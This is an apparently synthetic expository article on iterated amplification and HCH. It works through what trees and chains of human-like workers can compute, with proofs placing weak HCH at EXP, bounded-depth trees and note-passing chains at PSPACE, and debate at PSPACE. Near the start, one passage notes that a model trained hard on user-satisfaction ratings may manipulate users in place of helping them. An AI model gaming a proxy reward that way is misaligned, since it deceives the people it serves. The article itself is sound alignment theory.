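# What human decomposition can compute in iterated amplification

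## Iterated amplification and the computations it describes

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on work that no person can do, or even check, unaided. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the system, and combines their answers into an answer to the original question. The developers then train the system to give that answer directly, and repeat the process with the improved system. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied the same scheme with human workers in mind.

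### The missing training signal

To train a machine-learning model, developers need a training signal, which is a way to tell how well the model is doing. Sometimes a program can supply it, for instance by counting the score in a game of Go. Often people supply it, by labelling images or judging whether a car drives well. But for some tasks, neither programs nor people can supply it. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of designing a transit system, making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can demonstrate these tasks as well as we would want, or take in enough of the situation to grade an attempt.

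Developers could wait to see the results, but it may take ten years to learn whether a transit system was a good one. They could also reward something easier to measure that usually goes along with what they want. User-reported satisfaction is a reasonable proxy for long-term benefit to society until a model is trained hard to maximize it. The model may then get higher ratings by manipulating users than by helping them.

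Amplification requires less of the person. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that a person who cannot do a whole task can still break a piece of it into smaller pieces, and can do very small instances directly. For example, a person could divide the job of defending a collection of servers and routers into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. After enough further divisions, the work becomes something like deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. It is easy to accept that people can do the small instances, but much less clear that they can always find the pieces, and most of the argument about amplification is about whether they can.

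### One round of training

Let H be the person and X the current model. One round goes like this:

1. H receives a question, Q.
2. H writes a sub-question and a copy of X answers it. H reads the answer, writes another sub-question, and carries on up to some fixed number of them.
3. H writes an answer, A, to the original question.
4. The developers train X to produce A when it receives Q alone, with no sub-questions and no H.
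5. In the next round, copies of the newly trained X answer H's sub-questions.

Steps 1 to 3 are *amplification*, because H working with several copies of X can answer more than X can alone. Step 4 is *distillation*, which transfers the ability of that slow team to one fast model. Each sub-question that H gives to a fresh copy of X is a *sub-call*.

At the beginning X answers at random, so its copies are no help and X can only learn to imitate the answers H can give alone. Once X gives those simple answers reliably, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions. X then learns to answer these too, and the range of questions it can answer grows. The copies don't have to work together efficiently. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies working together do ten per cent better than one, that is enough of a signal to improve X.

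H's time is expensive, so they also train a second model to imitate H's part in the process, that is, the choice of sub-questions and the writing of the final answer. This model then generates most of the training data. They expected it to need far fewer examples than X, since splitting a question and combining the replies is easier than answering the question from scratch. (In their own experiments a hand-written algorithm played H, which leaves open how well people would do.)

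Iterated amplification uses no outside score at any stage. How H divides the question and weighs the replies implicitly determines what counts as a good answer. The method might therefore work on tasks that start without a training signal, and it also depends heavily on H's abilities.

### HCH

Suppose distillation were perfect, so that each new X gave exactly the same answers as the team it learned from. After one round, X would answer as H does alone. After two rounds, it would answer as H does with the help of several people like H, and after three rounds, those helpers would have helpers. So after *n* rounds, X would answer as a tree of people *n* levels deep would.

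Such trees grow quickly. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If every copy can delegate to 100 more, a tree of three levels contains 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 people. A tree of five levels contains about 101 million, whose combined work adds up to some 2,900 years. Nobody is going to run a tree that size with people. Each round of training assembles only one H and one layer of helpers, which have learned to imitate the rest of the tree.

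The idealised tree with no size limit is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". The abbreviation contains itself because HCH is defined as a person answering a question while free to consult HCH. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* starts from the finite case, where f(x, n) is the answer to a task x when the whole tree may use at most n calls to H. HCH is the limiting case in which n has no bound.

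This definition does not involve machine learning. How H responds to every message determines how HCH answers every question, provided the delegation ends. So one can ask what HCH can compute without first deciding whether any real training process would get close to it.

### Multiplying 351 by 5019

Ought illustrates the tree with an arithmetic problem. H has 15 minutes to answer the question "What is 351 × 5019?" H asks three sub-questions instead of doing the multiplication.

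| Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is 300 × 5019? | 1,505,700 |
| What is 50 × 5019? | 250,950 |
| What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019? | 1,761,669 |

H then replies with 1,761,669. H split the problem using 351 = 300 + 50 + 1, and the last part needs no sub-call because 1 × 5019 is 5019. A separate instance of H handles each sub-question and can divide it again. The instance that receives 300 × 5019 might ask for 3 × 5019, get 15,057, and append two zeros, without learning that the original problem involved 351.

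Anyone could do this sum on paper well within the 15 minutes. The example becomes interesting when the numbers have thousands of digits, because then no single H has time to finish and the division of labour is doing real work. (With a million digits H could not even read the question, and would need some way of referring to a number without looking at it.)

The third sub-question contains the answers to the first two, so H could write it only after reading them. The example treats every sub-call as returning at once, but real helpers take time, so H would have to wait. If H's clock keeps running during the wait, the entire tree has to finish within H's own 15 minutes and delegation gains nothing.

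Ought considers three ways to handle the wait while H's sub-calls are answered. The first is to pause the clock, though this in effect gives H extra time to think. The second is to bring in a new worker after every sub-call, who continues from the previous worker's notes. The third is to have H write a simple program in advance that combines the answers when they arrive, without anyone reading them. Ought prefers the second. The choice matters because a program fixed in advance cannot react to a surprising answer as a reader can.

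### Which functions can the tree compute?

If each H can do only a short piece of work, which functions from questions to answers can the whole tree compute? Ought frames the question as which tasks, if any, the tree could not do.

A tree whose members can refer to stored data can run any algorithm, because each H could carry out a single step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Ought concluded in a May 2018 talk that if such a system fails at a problem, the reason must be that people working in short stretches could not come up with the right program, not that the system could not run it. This argument is correct, but it does not address how many steps the computation takes or how many people have to wait for one another, and it does not apply to every version of the scheme.

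The versions differ in four features. The *combining step* turns the answers to the sub-questions into an answer to the question. A person or a program written beforehand can do this, or there may be no combining step if the tree simply passes a reply upwards. *Message size* is how much one H can tell another. *Depth* is the largest number of nested sub-calls open at one time. The fourth feature is *H's own knowledge*, since a tree of physicists starts with knowledge that a tree of people who have never heard of supersymmetry lacks. Changing any of these features can change what the tree is able to compute, sometimes greatly.

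### Classes of problems

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs as the input gets longer. If the input has length *n*, a *polynomial* amount grows like some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*², and an *exponential* amount grows like 2ⁿ. For an input of length 100, *n*² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Strictly speaking, the classes below contain only yes-or-no problems, but one can recover a long answer by asking about its digits one at a time.

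**P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Multiplication is one of them, because the school method takes roughly *n*² steps to multiply two *n*-digit numbers.

**NP** contains the problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is easy because there are only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way of finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group of 300.

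**PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to join two opposite sides. A computer can do this by following one line of play to its end, backing up, and trying the next. The number of lines is exponential, but the computer only has to store the current one, which has at most one move per cell of the board.

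**EXP** contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. One example is to decide, given a program and a number *t*, whether the program stops within *t* steps. The obvious method is to run the program for up to *t* steps. This can take time exponential in the length of the question, because a number with only 30 digits can stand for almost 10³⁰ steps.

Each class contains the one before it. P lies inside NP because a computer that can solve a problem in polynomial time can check a proposed solution by solving the problem itself. NP lies inside PSPACE because a computer can try every candidate solution in turn, reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a computer with *s* bits of memory has only about 2ˢ possible states. If it runs for longer than that, it has returned to an earlier state and will loop forever, so any computation that finishes does so in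 exponential time.

Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that P and EXP differ, because exponential time can solve some problems that polynomial time cannot, including the question about stopping within *t* steps. So at least one of the three inclusions in the chain must be strict. Nobody has proved which one, or that PSPACE differs from EXP, although most researchers think it does. An AI-generated proof in November 2026 settled an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, but Fortnow judged in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it provides no technique for separating the ordinary classes.

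If one version of the amplification tree can solve everything in PSPACE and another everything in EXP, the second is more powerful only if the two classes differ. It is reasonable to assume they do, but assumptions of this kind sometimes turn out to be false. Many hardness results relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve a standard NP problem. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts how OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false.

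### Oracles

The classes above are about computers, but H is a person, so we also need the idea of an *oracle*, a black box attached to a computer. A program can ask the oracle a question and get the answer in one step, however hard the answer is to compute, but it can't see inside the oracle. With an oracle for the friendship problem above, a computer could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, because they all translate into that one.

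An oracle is a natural way to model H because, as Ought writes, "she is a human, her brain is a black box to us." Whether a theorem about trees of short programs carries over to trees of such black boxes depends on the proof. A proof *relativises* if it still holds when every party can consult the same oracle. The arguments just given for the order of the classes all relativise, since they only involve running computations and counting states.

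Such arguments cannot settle some other questions. P and NP are equal relative to some oracles but not others, so no proof that relativises can decide whether they are equal. Baker, Gill and Solovay showed this in 1975, and *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) lists it among three proven barriers to settling P versus NP. Some well-known theorems also have proofs that do not relativise. One of them equates PSPACE with the problems whose answers a powerful but untrusted party can prove to a limited checker through a series of questions and replies. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that its proof fails when oracles are added, and for some oracles the theorem itself is false. So a result about amplification whose proof depends on the inner workings of H can hold when H is a short program but fail when H is a person.

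## What a team can compute when people read and combine the answers

A theorem about HCH needs an exact description of H, and nobody has one of a person. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, replaces the person with a polynomial-time procedure. The post compares several proposals for training AI systems by how hard a problem each could solve if training went as well as possible. For amplification, Hubinger makes three assumptions:

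- H can carry out any procedure that runs in polynomial time, and nothing slower. Without help, H can therefore solve the problems in P and no others.
- H can put a question to the model X and get the reply in one step, as with an oracle.
- Training works perfectly. X reaches the best possible score on its training objective, however much computation that takes.

For every question *q*, an optimal X therefore gives the same answer as H does with X's help, written X(*q*) = H(*q*, X).

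Hubinger then defines what it means for a scheme to *access* a complexity class. For every problem in the class, H must have a strategy that forces every optimal model to answer the problem correctly. H chooses the strategy to suit the problem, but doesn't need to be able to check the answer. H only has to know that a model with a perfect score would give the right one. (How closely a real person resembles a polynomial-time procedure is a separate matter.)

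The tree in this section is *weak HCH*, in which every message must be short enough for H to read in full. *Strong HCH*, which also lets messages refer to data that H has not read, can do more.

"Short enough" has to mean polynomial in the length *n* of the original question, and H's working time must also be polynomial in *n*. If each H instead had time polynomial in the length of the incoming message, each could add one symbol before sending it on, and after 2ⁿ people the message would be more than 2ⁿ symbols long. In one proof, Hubinger rules this out by having H reply with an empty message to anything too long to read.

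### A row of cells

Imagine a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step all the cells change at once, and the new value of a cell depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so a list of eight results is enough to fix the rule. Mathematicians call this one Rule 110:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
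|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(The name comes from the bottom line, since 01101110 is the number 110 in binary.)

H receives a starting row and the question "What is cell *j* at step *t*?" If *t* is 0, H reads the answer off the starting row. Otherwise H asks for cells *j* − 1, *j* and *j* + 1 at step *t* − 1, reads the three replies, and looks up the result in the list. Each sub-question has to include the starting row, because the copy of the system that answers it has no other information about the problem.

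For example, suppose the starting row has a single 1, in cell 5, and H wants to know cell 4 at step 3. These are all the values that anyone in the tree has to find:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1 | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Step 2 | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Step 3 | | | | 0 | | | |

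The H at the top receives 1, 1 and 1 for cells 3, 4 and 5 at step 2, and replies 0.

Without stored answers, this takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 calls to H. But the table has only 16 entries, because neighbouring cells depend on some of the same cells. For example, three different people ask for cell 4 at step 1. In general, there are (3^(*t*+1) − 1)/2 calls and (*t* + 1)² distinct questions. At *t* = 20, that is 5.2 billion calls for 441 distinct questions. The definition of HCH does not limit the number of calls, so the repetition does not restrict what the tree can compute.

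Next, let the starting row have *n* cells and let *t* be 2ⁿ. Under Rule 110, the leftmost 1 gains a 1 on its left at every step while the right end stays fixed, so the row grows by one cell per step. For *n* = 100, the row at step *t* is about 1.27 × 10³⁰ cells wide, and no H could read it.

Asking about one cell doesn't require writing out the whole row. The question consists of the 100 cells of the starting row, the number *t*, which has 31 digits, and the number *j*, which has at most 31 digits and a minus sign. That comes to about 160 characters. The row grows like 2ⁿ, but *t* and *j* need only about *n* binary digits each.

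Every optimal model must also answer these questions correctly. At step 0, H answers without help, so an optimal X gives the correct answer. At step 1, H combines three correct answers about step 0, so H's answer is correct and X has to match it. The same argument applies to each later step, up to step 2ⁿ.

Rule 110 looks like a toy, but it can do the work of a computer. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting *t* steps of it is P-complete, which means that one can efficiently translate every problem in P into a prediction of this kind. They did so by showing that the rule can simulate any Turing machine in polynomial time. (The starting row for such a simulation has a repeating pattern on either side instead of endless zeros, but H can still work out any cell of it from the cell's number.)

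### From PSPACE to EXP

A Turing machine works on a tape, which is a row of cells that each hold a symbol. Its head is at one of the cells, and the machine is in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, the machine looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write there, whether to move the head one cell left or right or leave it in place, and the next state.

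In Hubinger's original proof about weak HCH, each message contains a Turing machine's state, its entire tape and the position of its head. H works out one step of the machine and sends the result to another copy of the system. When the machine accepts or rejects, the H who sees this reports the outcome, and everyone further up returns the same answer. An optimal model therefore answers correctly whenever the machine halts. This method works as long as the tape fits in a message of polynomial length, so the proof shows that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. The method fails when a computation fills an exponentially long tape, as it would for the row at step 2¹⁰⁰.

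The same post had a stronger result for a different proposal, AI safety via market making, which trains one model to predict what H will conclude and another to find arguments that change the prediction. Hubinger reached EXP for this proposal by having H consider single cells of the tape instead of the whole tape. It was not clear at first whether the method would also work for amplification, so the post listed weak HCH under PSPACE. One reader sketched a cell-by-cell argument for weak HCH in the comments. On 22 July 2020 Hubinger published a follow-up that raised weak HCH to EXP. Sam Eisenstat helped with part of the proof.

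To understand the proof, we can first treat the tape like a row in Rule 110, with each cell recording its symbol and, if the head is there, the machine's state. Each cell's contents would then depend only on three cells one step earlier. But to tell whether the machine has accepted, H needs to know its state, which is recorded only at the head's position, and that could be any of exponentially many cells.

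Hubinger's strategy avoids the search because it counts positions from the head. Cell 0 is always the cell under the head, cell −1 is the one to its left and cell 1 the one to its right. Let *p* be the original problem. H then has to deal with five kinds of message:

| Message | What H has to find | What H does |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Does the machine accept? | Calculates a number of steps *f* by which the machine must have stopped, sends the message *p*:*f*, and replies according to the state that comes back |
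| *p*:0 | The state and the symbol under the head at the start | Replies with the starting state and the first symbol of the input |
| *p*:*i* | The state and the symbol under the head after *i* steps | Asks for both after *i* − 1 steps, and for the symbols just left and right of the head at that time, then applies the machine's table |
| *p*:0:*j* | The symbol *j* places from the head at the start | Reads it off the input, or replies "blank" |
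| *p*:*i*:*j* | The symbol *j* places from the head after *i* steps | Asks for the state and the symbol under the head after *i* − 1 steps, works out how the head moved, and finds out what was in the cell before the move |

In the last case, let *h* be the movement of the head in step *i*, which is −1, 0 or 1. A cell that is now *j* places from the head was *j* + *h* places from it before the step. If *j* + *h* is not 0, the machine did not write to the cell in this step, so H sends *p*:(*i* − 1):(*j* + *h*) and repeats the reply. If *j* + *h* is 0, the head was on this cell, so H replies with the symbol that the machine wrote in this step.

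For example, a machine can add 1 to a binary number by starting at the right-hand digit. Whenever it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. When it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. If the input is 11, then after two steps both digits are 0 and the head is on the blank to their left. To find the symbol one place to the right of the head at this point, H asks about step 1 and learns that the machine was reading a 1, so it must have moved left. Then *h* = −1 and *j* + *h* = 0, so H replies with the symbol that the machine wrote before it moved, which is 0.

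The table above corrects two slips in the follow-up. In the published version, H replies here with the symbol from before the machine wrote, which would be 1, and the strategy starts the machine on an empty tape, which loses the input. Neither correction changes the argument.

H needs only polynomial time. A problem in EXP takes at most exponentially many steps in *n*, so *f* has polynomially many digits and H can calculate it and write it down. (A machine that stops earlier stays in its final state.) The position *j* starts at −1 or 1 and changes by at most one each time H goes back a step, so it never exceeds the number of steps and H can write it down too. Each H sends at most three messages and consults one fixed table. Since *i* falls by one with every sub-call, the delegation ends, and the step-by-step argument for Rule 110 shows that an optimal model answers every question correctly.

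Weak HCH therefore accesses EXP. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) use a similar cell-by-cell argument to prove that a language model that calls itself can do the same with a short context.

The improvement comes entirely from choosing better questions. H is no more capable than before, and the messages are not any longer. In the original proof, the whole tape had to fit into a message, but here the tree as a whole represents the tape, and each person learns the contents of roughly three cells at a time.

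### Why weak HCH cannot go beyond EXP

Hubinger proves only lower bounds on what weak HCH can compute, but a cleverer set of questions would not let it compute more. There are only exponentially many short questions, and an ordinary computer can work out the answers to all of them in exponential time.

Suppose that no message is longer than *m* symbols, where *m* is polynomial in *n*, and that there are *k* different symbols. Then the number of possible messages, N, is less than *k*^(*m*+1), which is exponential in *m*. The computer makes a table with one line for every possible question and proceeds as follows:

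1. At the start, every answer is blank.
2. The computer goes through the blank lines in order and runs H's procedure on each question. When H asks a sub-question, the computer looks for the answer in the table. If the answer is there, H continues. If it is still blank, the computer leaves this question and moves on to the next.
3. Whenever H reaches an answer, the computer writes it into the table.
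4. At the end of the table the computer starts again from the top. It stops after a pass in which it has not filled in anything new.

The first pass fills in answers to at least the questions that H can answer without help. The second adds answers to those for which H needs only answers from the first pass, and so on. If the delegation for the original question ends, that question eventually gets an answer.

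Every pass except the last fills in at least one line, so there are at most N + 1 passes. Each pass runs H at most N times. A run takes polynomially many steps, and finding a sub-question in the table means reading at most N lines. The total is about N³ times a polynomial. If N is around 2^*m*, then N³ is around 2^(3*m*), which is still exponential. So weak HCH can solve only problems in EXP, and together with the lower bound this means it solves exactly the problems in EXP.

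Storing the answers is essential here. With Rule 110 and *t* = 2ⁿ, there are roughly 4ⁿ distinct questions, which is exponential in *n*. A computer that followed the tree call by call without storing answers would make more than 3^(2ⁿ) calls, which is far more than exponential. The tree's size greatly overstates what it can compute because so many of its calls repeat the same questions.

The computer in this argument runs H and records the replies, but it doesn't need to examine how H works. The argument therefore relativises, meaning that a computer that could consult H as an oracle could also fill in the table.

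Some questions may never get an answer. If H answers question *q* by asking *q* again, the tree grows forever and never returns an answer. The condition X(*q*) = H(*q*, X) is different, because every possible answer satisfies it if H just repeats X's answer, and none does if H always gives the opposite answer. H could use this to enforce a rule by contradicting X whenever X's other answers break it, so that only a model that follows the rule could get a perfect score. The limit of EXP applies only to delegation that ends, so it does not cover such strategies.

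H can make sure the recursion ends by including a number in each question and lowering it with every sub-call, as with *t* for Rule 110. A question about Go could be "Who wins from this position if the game stops after *k* more moves?" H asks the same question about the position after each legal move, with *k* − 1 in place of *k*, and checks whether any of those moves wins for the player making it. When *k* reaches 0, H counts the score. Positions may repeat during the game, but a question never leads back to itself because *k* falls with each sub-call.

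### How depth changes the answer

In the strategy for EXP, each sub-call goes back one step in the computation. A computation of 2ⁿ steps therefore needs sub-calls nested 2ⁿ deep, with a person waiting at every level. If the depth can only be polynomial, the class of problems the team can solve shrinks to PSPACE.

A computer with polynomial memory can work out the answer of any such tree by following one branch at a time, as it does with the lines of play in Hex. When H asks a sub-question, the computer saves H's progress, works out the reply, erases the working, and then returns to H. If the same sub-question comes up again, the computer repeats the work. It stores only the questions that are still open, one for each of the polynomially many levels. The notes on each question are polynomial in length because H works in polynomial time, so everything fits in polynomial memory, although going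 through the entire tree may take exponential time.

Polynomial depth is also enough for everything in PSPACE if H repeatedly halves the computation. The strategy in Hubinger's original proof isn't enough to show this, because H passes the tape on once per step and the machine may take exponentially many steps.

If Rule 110 runs on a ring of 100 cells, the row cannot grow, so a whole row fits in a message. To find the row 2¹⁰⁰ steps after a given row, H first asks for the row after 2⁹⁹ steps, reads the reply, and then asks for the row 2⁹⁹ steps after that one. Each question divides in the same way until a single step is left, which H works out directly. The tree contains about 2.5 × 10³⁰ calls but has only 101 levels of people. Each open question requires a note of at most two rows, so the stack holds about 20,000 cells.

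The same strategy works for any machine with a polynomial amount of memory. If a machine with *s* bits of memory stops at all, it stops within about 2ˢ steps, so about *s* halvings are enough. Halving doesn't help with the original, growing row, because H would have to read the row at the halfway point, and that row may be 10³⁰ cells wide.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) also gave PSPACE as the class for debate in *AI safety via debate*. In a debate, two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then H decides which one won. The paper treats H as a polynomial-time judge, as Hubinger later did, and assumes that both debaters play as well as possible. With no statements, H can solve only the problems in P. One statement gives NP, since a debater can supply a solution for H to check. Each further statement may add more problems, and polynomially many statements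 give PSPACE.

The proof for long simulations also uses halving. One debater, Alice, states the row after 2¹⁰⁰ steps and the row after 2⁹⁹ steps. If her final row is wrong, at least one of the two halves contains an error, and her opponent, Bob, picks the half to examine. After about 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which H can check. The debate follows only the path that Bob chooses through the tree. In the amplification tree, H has no opponent to point to the error, so H needs an answer for both halves every time.

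This difference can make a debate much shorter than the corresponding tree is deep. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing the best holiday destination when H can compare any two. A debate needs two statements. Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if there is one, so Alice can only win by naming the best. A tree of people who each compare two destinations needs about ten levels for 1,000 destinations, because each level halves the number left.

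With polynomially many statements or levels, both methods reach PSPACE. Irving and colleagues explain that amplification corresponds to "polynomial depth recursion", which is one way to define the class. Hubinger's later result doesn't contradict this, because it concerns trees with no limit on depth.

The limit probably excludes the general form of Go. If a game must end after a polynomial number of moves, the question of who wins after *k* more moves leads to a tree of polynomial depth, and the problem is in PSPACE. If *k* can be exponentially large, the questions stay short, because *k* still has only polynomially many digits, but the tree becomes exponentially deep. Yang and colleagues point out that the general form of Go is EXP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in EXP. If trees of polynomial depth could solve it, PSPACE and EXP would be the same class, which few researchers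 expect.

At the other extreme, a tree of constant depth adds nothing in these terms. If each H can ask at most *r* sub-questions, where *r* is polynomial in *n*, a tree with *d* levels below the top contains at most 1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^*d* calls, which is polynomial for a fixed *d*. One H with polynomial time could do all of it alone, though the polynomial may be very large. For example, a tree with *r* = 100 and *d* = 3 has about a million people but still counts as no gain.

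The table lists the exact class for each arrangement, assuming that H works in polynomial time, the length of every message is polynomial in the length of the original question, the delegation ends, and the AI systems perform optimally.

| Arrangement | Limit on depth or length | Class | How H reaches it | Why H cannot exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H alone | No sub-calls | P | H solves the problem directly | H has only polynomial time |
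| Weak HCH | Constant depth | P | H solves the problem directly | The tree has only polynomially many calls |
| Weak HCH | Polynomial depth | PSPACE | H halves the computation | The open questions fit in polynomial memory |
| Weak HCH | No limit | EXP | H asks about single cells | A computer can fill in a table of all short questions |
| Debate (Irving and colleagues) | Polynomially many statements | PSPACE | H judges a single path through the argument | A computer can search all possible debates in polynomial memory |

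## Passing a task on without seeing the answer

The strategy that takes weak HCH up to EXP keeps a person waiting at each of up to 2ⁿ levels. The proof doesn't count this waiting time, because H gets X's reply one step after asking. Ought envisions workers who have 15 minutes each, so it considered pausing the clock, bringing in a new worker after every sub-call, or having H write a program in advance that combines the answers. Pausing the clock gives H extra time to think, and Ought prefers to bring in new workers.

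Suppose a worker has to find cell 4 at step 3 in the Rule 110 example. The worker asks for cell 3 at step 2 and leaves. When the reply arrives, another worker takes over the question with the sub-questions and answers so far, asks for the next cell, and leaves too. Anything the first worker was thinking but didn't write down is lost. Ought thinks this is probably acceptable if workers can add notes. It even considers giving each worker the full 15 minutes to make a single change to the notes.

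With a program written in advance, the first worker would send all three sub-questions at once, and the program would look up the result in the list for Rule 110. Ought objects that this limits H to "computations that are tail-recursive with respect to human computation."

Bringing in new workers does not lower the complexity class that the process can reach. If H is a polynomial-time procedure, everything H has in mind at a given moment fits into notes of polynomial length, and the next worker can read them and carry on. In the strategy for EXP, the notes need to contain only the question and up to three replies. The stack can still be 2ⁿ levels high, but it now consists of notes, and no person has to wait. Real workers may be unable to write down everything they have understood, so they could lose more than the model suggests.

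Ought's objection to programs written in advance can mean two things. In the broad sense, no *person* does anything after the sub-calls, but a program may still combine several answers, as with the lookup for Rule 110. In the narrow sense, H hands the task to one other copy of the system, and that copy's answer becomes the answer to H's task with no further processing. Programmers call this tail recursion. It is much more restrictive than the broad sense because there is only one answer, so a program has nothing to combine.

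### Tail recursion

A function is recursive if it calls itself, and tail-recursive if the call is the last thing it does, so that it returns that call's result unchanged. The standard method for finding the largest number that divides two others is tail-recursive. An H who receives 5019 and 351 divides the first by the second, gets a remainder of 105, and asks the same question about 351 and 105. The next questions are about 105 and 36, 36 and 33, 33 and 3, and 3 and 0. The sixth person replies with 3, and the other five repeat it.

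The earlier way of multiplying 351 by 5019 was not tail-recursive, because H had to add up the parts after receiving them. But H can move the addition into the question by asking "What is *a* × *b* + *c*?" If *a* is odd, H adds *b* to *c*. Then H halves *a*, rounding down, doubles *b*, and passes the new question on. Whoever receives a question with *a* = 1 replies with *b* + *c*.

| Person | *a* | *b* | *c* |
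|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 351 | 5,019 | 0 |
| 2 | 175 | 10,038 | 5,019 |
| 3 | 87 | 20,076 | 15,057 |
| 4 | 43 | 40,152 | 35,133 |
| 5 | 21 | 80,304 | 75,285 |
| 6 | 10 | 160,608 | 155,589 |
| 7 | 5 | 321,216 | 155,589 |
| 8 | 2 | 642,432 | 476,805 |
| 9 | 1 | 1,284,864 | 476,805 |

The ninth person replies with 1,761,669, as before. The question now includes the unfinished additions, in *c*. This trick works for any recursive computation as long as the message has room for all the unfinished work. One number is enough for the multiplication, but in other computations the unfinished work accumulates.

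### A chain of workers

The first eight people in such a chain only repeat what the ninth says, so the ninth can reply directly to whoever asked the original question, and the others don't have to wait. The chain then becomes a line of workers who each read their predecessor's notes, work for 15 minutes, and write notes for their successor.

Ought describes this arrangement separately, under the name *iteration*. With three calls to H it has the form

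f(*x*, 3) = H(*x*, 0, H(*x*, 1, H(*x*, 2, "init"))).

The worker in the innermost call goes first and receives the question *x*, the number of calls remaining (2), and the blank starting notes "init". The second worker receives *x*, the new count (1), and the first worker's notes. The third worker knows that no calls remain and writes the final answer.

Iteration and tail recursion are the same thing in different notation. To turn a chain of workers into tail recursion, we have each worker send the sub-question "Here are *x*, the number of calls remaining and my notes; please finish the job" and return the reply unchanged. To go the other way, we treat each sub-question as a set of notes. If the tail recursion finishes early, the remaining workers copy out the answer.

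The number of calls remaining ensures that the chain ends, and it can be exponentially large because H only has to write down its digits. Tracking this budget is also simpler than in a tree. For trees, Ought proposes that H set a maximum budget for every sub-call and get back a report of how much the sub-call used, since H may need some of the budget later. A worker in a chain makes no more calls after passing the task on, so it passes on all of the remaining budget.

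### Why notes reach PSPACE and no further

If, as before, H works in polynomial time and the notes are never longer than some polynomial in the length of the original question, the chain can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

The chain can solve only problems that a computer with polynomial memory can solve, because such a computer can imitate the whole chain. The computer stores the original question and the current notes, runs H on them, and replaces the old notes with the new ones. Since nobody returns to an earlier worker, the computer can erase the rest of that worker's work. It therefore needs only enough memory for the question, one set of notes and one run of H at a time, even if the chain is exponentially long. This argument relativises, since the computer only has to run H and save the output.

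The original PSPACE proof in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* already establishes the other direction. In that proof, each H sends the updated tape to X and returns X's answer unchanged, so the tape serves as the notes. The proof never uses H's ability to combine answers. In this form, it could not have reached EXP unless PSPACE and EXP are equal.

A chain can also do some things that seem to need a tree. For example, workers can find out who wins a game of Hex on a board with 121 cells by writing the current line of play in their notes. Each worker adds a move until the line ends. The next worker then records who won, takes back the last move and tries another. The notes contain at most 121 moves, plus a record of the alternatives already tried for each. A tree of people would have kept this information in its open sub-calls, at most 121 deep. In general, a stack of open questions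 fits into the notes if its depth is polynomial.

For Rule 110, the notes have to contain the row. In the small example with cell 4 at step 3, the chain looks like this:

| Worker | Steps left | Cells 1 to 7 in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 |

The fourth worker reads off cell 4 and replies 0. The chain needs four calls to H, compared with 40 for the tree, because each worker updates all the cells together and no one works out the same cell twice.

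On the ring of 100 cells, the chain needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰ workers to find the row after 2¹⁰⁰ steps, half the number of calls that the halving strategy needed. The notes consist of 100 cells and a number with at most 31 digits, while the stack for halving held about 20,000 cells.

But the method fails when the row can grow and *t* is 2ⁿ. For *n* = 100, the last workers would have to read and write a row of more than 10³⁰ cells. Leaving out cells too far away to affect the answer doesn't help enough, because a cell in the middle of the final row still depends on about 6 × 10²⁹ cells halfway through the computation. The tree avoids this problem because each open question concerns only one cell.

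It might be possible to predict the row from short notes that don't contain it. But Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine efficiently, so if such notes always worked for exponentially many steps, they could be used to solve every problem in EXP, and PSPACE would equal EXP. Nobody has ruled this out, so passing the task on computes less than combining answers only if the two classes differ.

### Summaries and nested contexts in language models

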